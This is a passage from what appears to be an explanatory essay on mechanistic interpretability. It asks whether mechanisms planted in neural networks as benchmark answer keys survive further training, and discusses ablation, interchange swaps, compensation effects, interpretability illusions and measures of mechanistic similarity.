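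That is plausible, but if we explained every failure this way, no result could count against the method. The five languages on which it failed even though the networks were right on every test string, at every length, are a useful check. One of these networks handled brackets nested up to three deep. The method found short programs for networks that handled depths of two, four and twelve, but for depth three it could not replace the layer normalisation with a fixed scaling. The depth-three network may compute in a more complicated way, or it may run much the same program but depend on normalisation in a way the method cannot express. Huang and colleagues concede that their method can miss a short program for this reason. With a planted network, a researcher would at least know that the program was there at the start.

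### Checkpoints, unusual inputs and controls

The same experiments show how three of the six tests can mislead. For two copying tasks, Huang and colleagues saved 11 checkpoints during training and tried to decompile each. The method succeeded on only one, the last checkpoint for its task. On the simpler task, the network at step 1,400 copied 99.9% of short strings correctly, 99.2% of strings with 51 to 100 tokens, and 81.0% of longer ones, but the method failed. It succeeded a little later on the finished network, which copied over 99% of strings correctly at every length.

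The algorithm may have appeared only in the last steps, or it may have existed earlier in a form that depended on normalisation. Huang and colleagues conclude only that normalisation played a role until the end. An extraction method can therefore start or stop working at a step where the mechanism did not change. A researcher with a planted network can run the swap tests at the same checkpoints. If the swaps still work when extraction breaks down, a failure of the method is more likely than a change in the mechanism.

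Inputs that separate two mechanisms are often unusual, and a network may treat unusual inputs differently. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were almost perfect on strings of up to 50 tokens, though nearly all of them were useless on the longest strings. When they compared the program with the network only on short strings, the method succeeded for three of the six. For those three, the program fits the network's behavior up to 50 tokens but does not describe it on longer strings. Similarly, if a fine-tuned network departs from the planted mechanism on an unusual input, that mechanism may still produce the network's answers on ordinary inputs. The departure rules out the claim that the planted mechanism explains *all* the network's answers. To rule out more, the researcher has to find inputs that separate the two mechanisms within the range the network was trained on.

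Control networks can mislead in the opposite direction, because training on the data may produce the planted mechanism without any planting. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights to find the most frequent character, and all ten yielded the same three-line program. Finding that program after further training would therefore be weak evidence that a planted copy had survived. Its location would be better evidence, because the ten networks had seven different graphs of active components after pruning, and a network would be unlikely to run the program in only the planted heads by chance. A single control is also not enough, since only seven of ten networks learned to handle long strings on the simpler copying task.

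### When ablation and swapping disagree

Suppose a network answers yes when its score is positive and no when it is negative. When the correct answer is yes, the planted component adds 10 to the score. Further training has added a late component that subtracts 70% of whatever the planted component contributes, and a separate route that adds 2. The score is therefore 10 − 7 + 2 = 5. When the correct answer is no, the signs are reversed.

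| Intervention on an input where yes is right | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes |
| Planted component set to zero | 2 | Yes |
| Separate route set to zero | 3 | Yes |
| Both set to zero | 0 | Neither |
| Planted component swapped with its value on a "no" input | −1 | No |
| Separate route swapped with its value on a "no" input | 1 | Yes |

The answer stays right when the planted component is ablated, which suggests that the component is idle, but swapping suggests that it controls the answer. The results differ because ablation only removes the component's signal, while the swap reverses it. The separate route is strong enough to determine the answer when the signal is removed, but not when it is reversed.

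The planted mechanism in this network still works, but the network now has a second route to the answer. Ablating only the planted component would wrongly suggest that it is idle, and swapping only that component would miss the other route. A full diagnosis also requires ablating both together, which shows that either is sufficient and that the network needs at least one, and recording the score as well as the answer, since the fall from 5 to 2 already shows that the planted component was contributing.

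### Networks that compensate for missing parts

Something similar happens in real language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word, and also by how much that score changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

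For most layers and prompts, replacement had a smaller effect than the direct contribution, although one would expect its effect to be at least as large because it can also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading word, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that word was missing. In the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

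The example above has the same proportion, since the planted component contributes 10 directly but removing it causes a loss of only 3. Both measurements are correct, but direct contribution and ablation effect are different quantities. McGrath and colleagues point out that more important components are also more likely to withstand ablation, so a weak effect is poor evidence that training has made a planted component idle. Ablation still provides some evidence, because the compensation was only partial.

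*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what researchers often call "self-repair" usually comes from a later component that opposes the signal all the time. On this account, ablation removes the signal that the component was opposing, and the network isn't reacting to damage. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on in response to damage, but ablations at intermediate strengths can.

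The table compares the network from the example with a second one, in which the planted component adds 5 and a backup adds 2 only if the planted component's output falls close to zero.

| Strength of the planted signal | Score with a constant counterweight | Score with an emergency backup |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 5 |
| Half | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Zero | 2 | 2 |
| Reversed | −1 | −5 |

The two networks' scores match when the signal is intact and when it is removed, but differ when it is at half strength and when it is reversed.

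Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in this way in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values between their activity on a true statement and on its false counterpart, and measured how much later units contributed at each value. If a unit opposes the signal constantly, its contribution should follow a straight line:

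E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, where 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses it. "Own" is what the unit contributes with the signal removed, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight.

Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at full, zero and reversed strength. The lines predicted the contributions at the half strengths well, with an out-of-sample R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect). An emergency switch would have produced a bend instead. But they chose the units by searching the weights for ones that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the results don't show how common counterweights are in general. Ahmad and colleagues also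 dispute an earlier study by Rushing and Nanda, which found self-repair noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

After further training, the answer key for a planted network has to include any constant counterweight, because it helps determine every score. An account of normal computation can leave out a backup that never switches on in normal use, but anyone interpreting an ablation still has to know about it.

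### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

Swapping can make an idle mechanism look active. This is unlikely if a researcher swaps the whole component that carried the planted variable. It is a risk when training may have moved the variable and the researcher searches the activations for a new direction (a weighted combination of several units) whose swap changes the answer.

For example, a network could have three units, P, D and R. P still carries the planted variable, at 1 for yes and −1 for no, but training has reduced its outgoing weight to zero. D has an outgoing weight of 3 but stays at 0 on every ordinary input. R carries the answer, also at 1 or −1, with an outgoing weight of 1. The network's output is 0 × P + 3 × D + R, so only R affects the output on ordinary inputs.

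A search might settle on the direction that combines P and D equally. P is 1 on a "yes" input and −1 on a "no" input, while D is 0 on both. Replacing the "yes" value along this direction with the "no" value subtracts 1 from both units, which leaves P at 0 and D at −1. The output falls from 1 to −3 + 1 = −2, and the answer flips. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the variable the network uses, although the network never used this direction before the intervention.

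Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned of this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that their definition of the illusion also covers some intuitively correct explanations. This objection is reasonable, because almost any direction has some part that later layers ignore, so finding one is not enough to dismiss a result.

In the example, it helps to swap P and D separately and to check whether the combined swap gives either unit an abnormal value. Swapping P alone changes nothing, and neither does swapping D alone, since D has the same value on both inputs. Swapping along the combined direction sets D to −1, a value it never takes on ordinary inputs. A swap that keeps every unit within its normal range is more trustworthy, though it can still produce an abnormal combination of normal values.

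### More than one correct circuit

Even perfect experiments may fit several explanations. The network in the ablation example has three components: the planted one, the one that subtracts 70% of its contribution, and the separate route. That makes eight possible circuits, including the empty one. If a circuit only has to give the right answer with everything else set to zero, six of the eight pass. The planted component alone and the separate route alone are both among the six, so they tie for the smallest circuit. If a circuit also has to reproduce the score of 5, only the one with all three components passes.

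So a method that returned only the separate route would be right by the first standard and wrong by the last. Nobody can call one of these circuits "the" ground truth without saying which standard applies. The planting record doesn't show which standard applies, because it describes only what someone put into the network.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a more general result from Méloux and colleagues (2025) that neither of the two usual ways to explain a network leads to a unique explanation. One way is to find a circuit and then interpret it, and the other is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The explanation isn't unique because several algorithms can fit the same circuit, and an algorithm can also fit more than one circuit.

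The programs Huang and colleagues extracted show both patterns. For each task, the researchers trained ten networks with the same design but different random starting weights.

| Task | Networks decompiled | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent character | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Sort numbers | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy a string with no repeated token | 7 | 3 | 3 |
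| Copy a string with no repeated pair of tokens | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy a string backwards | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The ten sorting networks all had the same active components and connections, but the method described them with two different programs. Some of that difference may come from the last stage, which looks for ready-made operations and may find one for only some of the networks.

### What counts as the same mechanism

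Whether a planted mechanism has survived training depends on the level at which it is described. Requiring identical weights is too strict because the first update changes them, and requiring only correct answers is too loose because any mechanism that produces them would count. Useful criteria lie in between, such as "the same algorithm in the same heads" or "the same algorithm anywhere".

Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare two networks at such a level without interpreting either. They call a network an implementation of an explanation if the explanation fits it, and they call two explanations equivalent if they have the same implementations. The level matters under this definition because an explanation that records every detail fits only one network, while one that specifies only inputs and outputs fits every network that gives those outputs for those inputs.

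To measure this, they make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour. They then test repeatedly whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share a mechanism, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, of 1. If they don't, the variant should nearly always be closer, which gives a congruity of 0.

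Sun and Toneva tested the congruity measure on six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four programs sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each program, they trained 100 transformers of different sizes, using the strict interchange training that produced InterpBench. Transformers with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between transformers with different sorting programs, and 0.01 between those with sorting programs and those with counting programs. The measure thus reflects partial similarity as well as identity, so a researcher has to decide how high a score must be before two mechanisms count as the same.

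The measure also worked fairly well on ordinary language models. Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families complete sentences with the right name in different ways. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

Their experiments compare separate networks and don't follow one network through further training. In principle, a researcher could compare a planted network with its own fine-tuned version in the same way. A low score would be evidence, independent of any extraction method, that the mechanism had changed. But making the variants requires knowing which components are unimportant, and Sun and Toneva count a component as unimportant if removing it leaves the behaviour unchanged. In the network from the ablation example,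 the planted component and the separate route would both count as unimportant if the researcher looked only at the answers, so a mistake about compensation would carry over into the comparison.

A high score would be harder to interpret. Linear similarity shows that two networks hold much the same information, but as with probes, they may use it differently. Changing the unimportant components makes information found only in those components differ between variants, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

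### Frozen weights or a renewed check

One response is to use planted networks as benchmarks only while their weights are frozen. The answer key then comes from how someone built the network, not from an experiment. This independence matters because many extraction methods use ablations and swaps, which are also the main tools for checking a key after training. In the ablation example, a researcher who disabled one component at a time and looked only at the network's answers would wrongly remove the planted component from the key. An extraction method that worked the same way would also omit the component, and it would get a perfect score because the key contained the same mistake.

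The opposing view is that a planted network remains usable after training if someone verifies the mechanism again. Frozen compiled networks are so orderly that a method's success on them is weak evidence that it will work on the networks people want to understand. Verification is also easier than extraction, because an extraction method has to search a whole network for an unknown mechanism, whereas a researcher with the planting record has one specific hypothesis, knows where to look, and can run the original network to predict the result of every swap.

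That check is worth little unless it covers several components at once, because single swaps missed joint effects in InterpBench's models. The renewed key should also state the level of description, the range of inputs and the exact version of the weights it applies to, because each of these can change the verdict.

Verifying the mechanism again after further training is the stronger approach, as long as the check includes interventions that the method under test does not use. These could be joint ablations or, if the method only deletes signals, reducing them to half strength. If the check and the method use the same intervention, their agreement adds little evidence, and only the frozen network provides an independent answer key.
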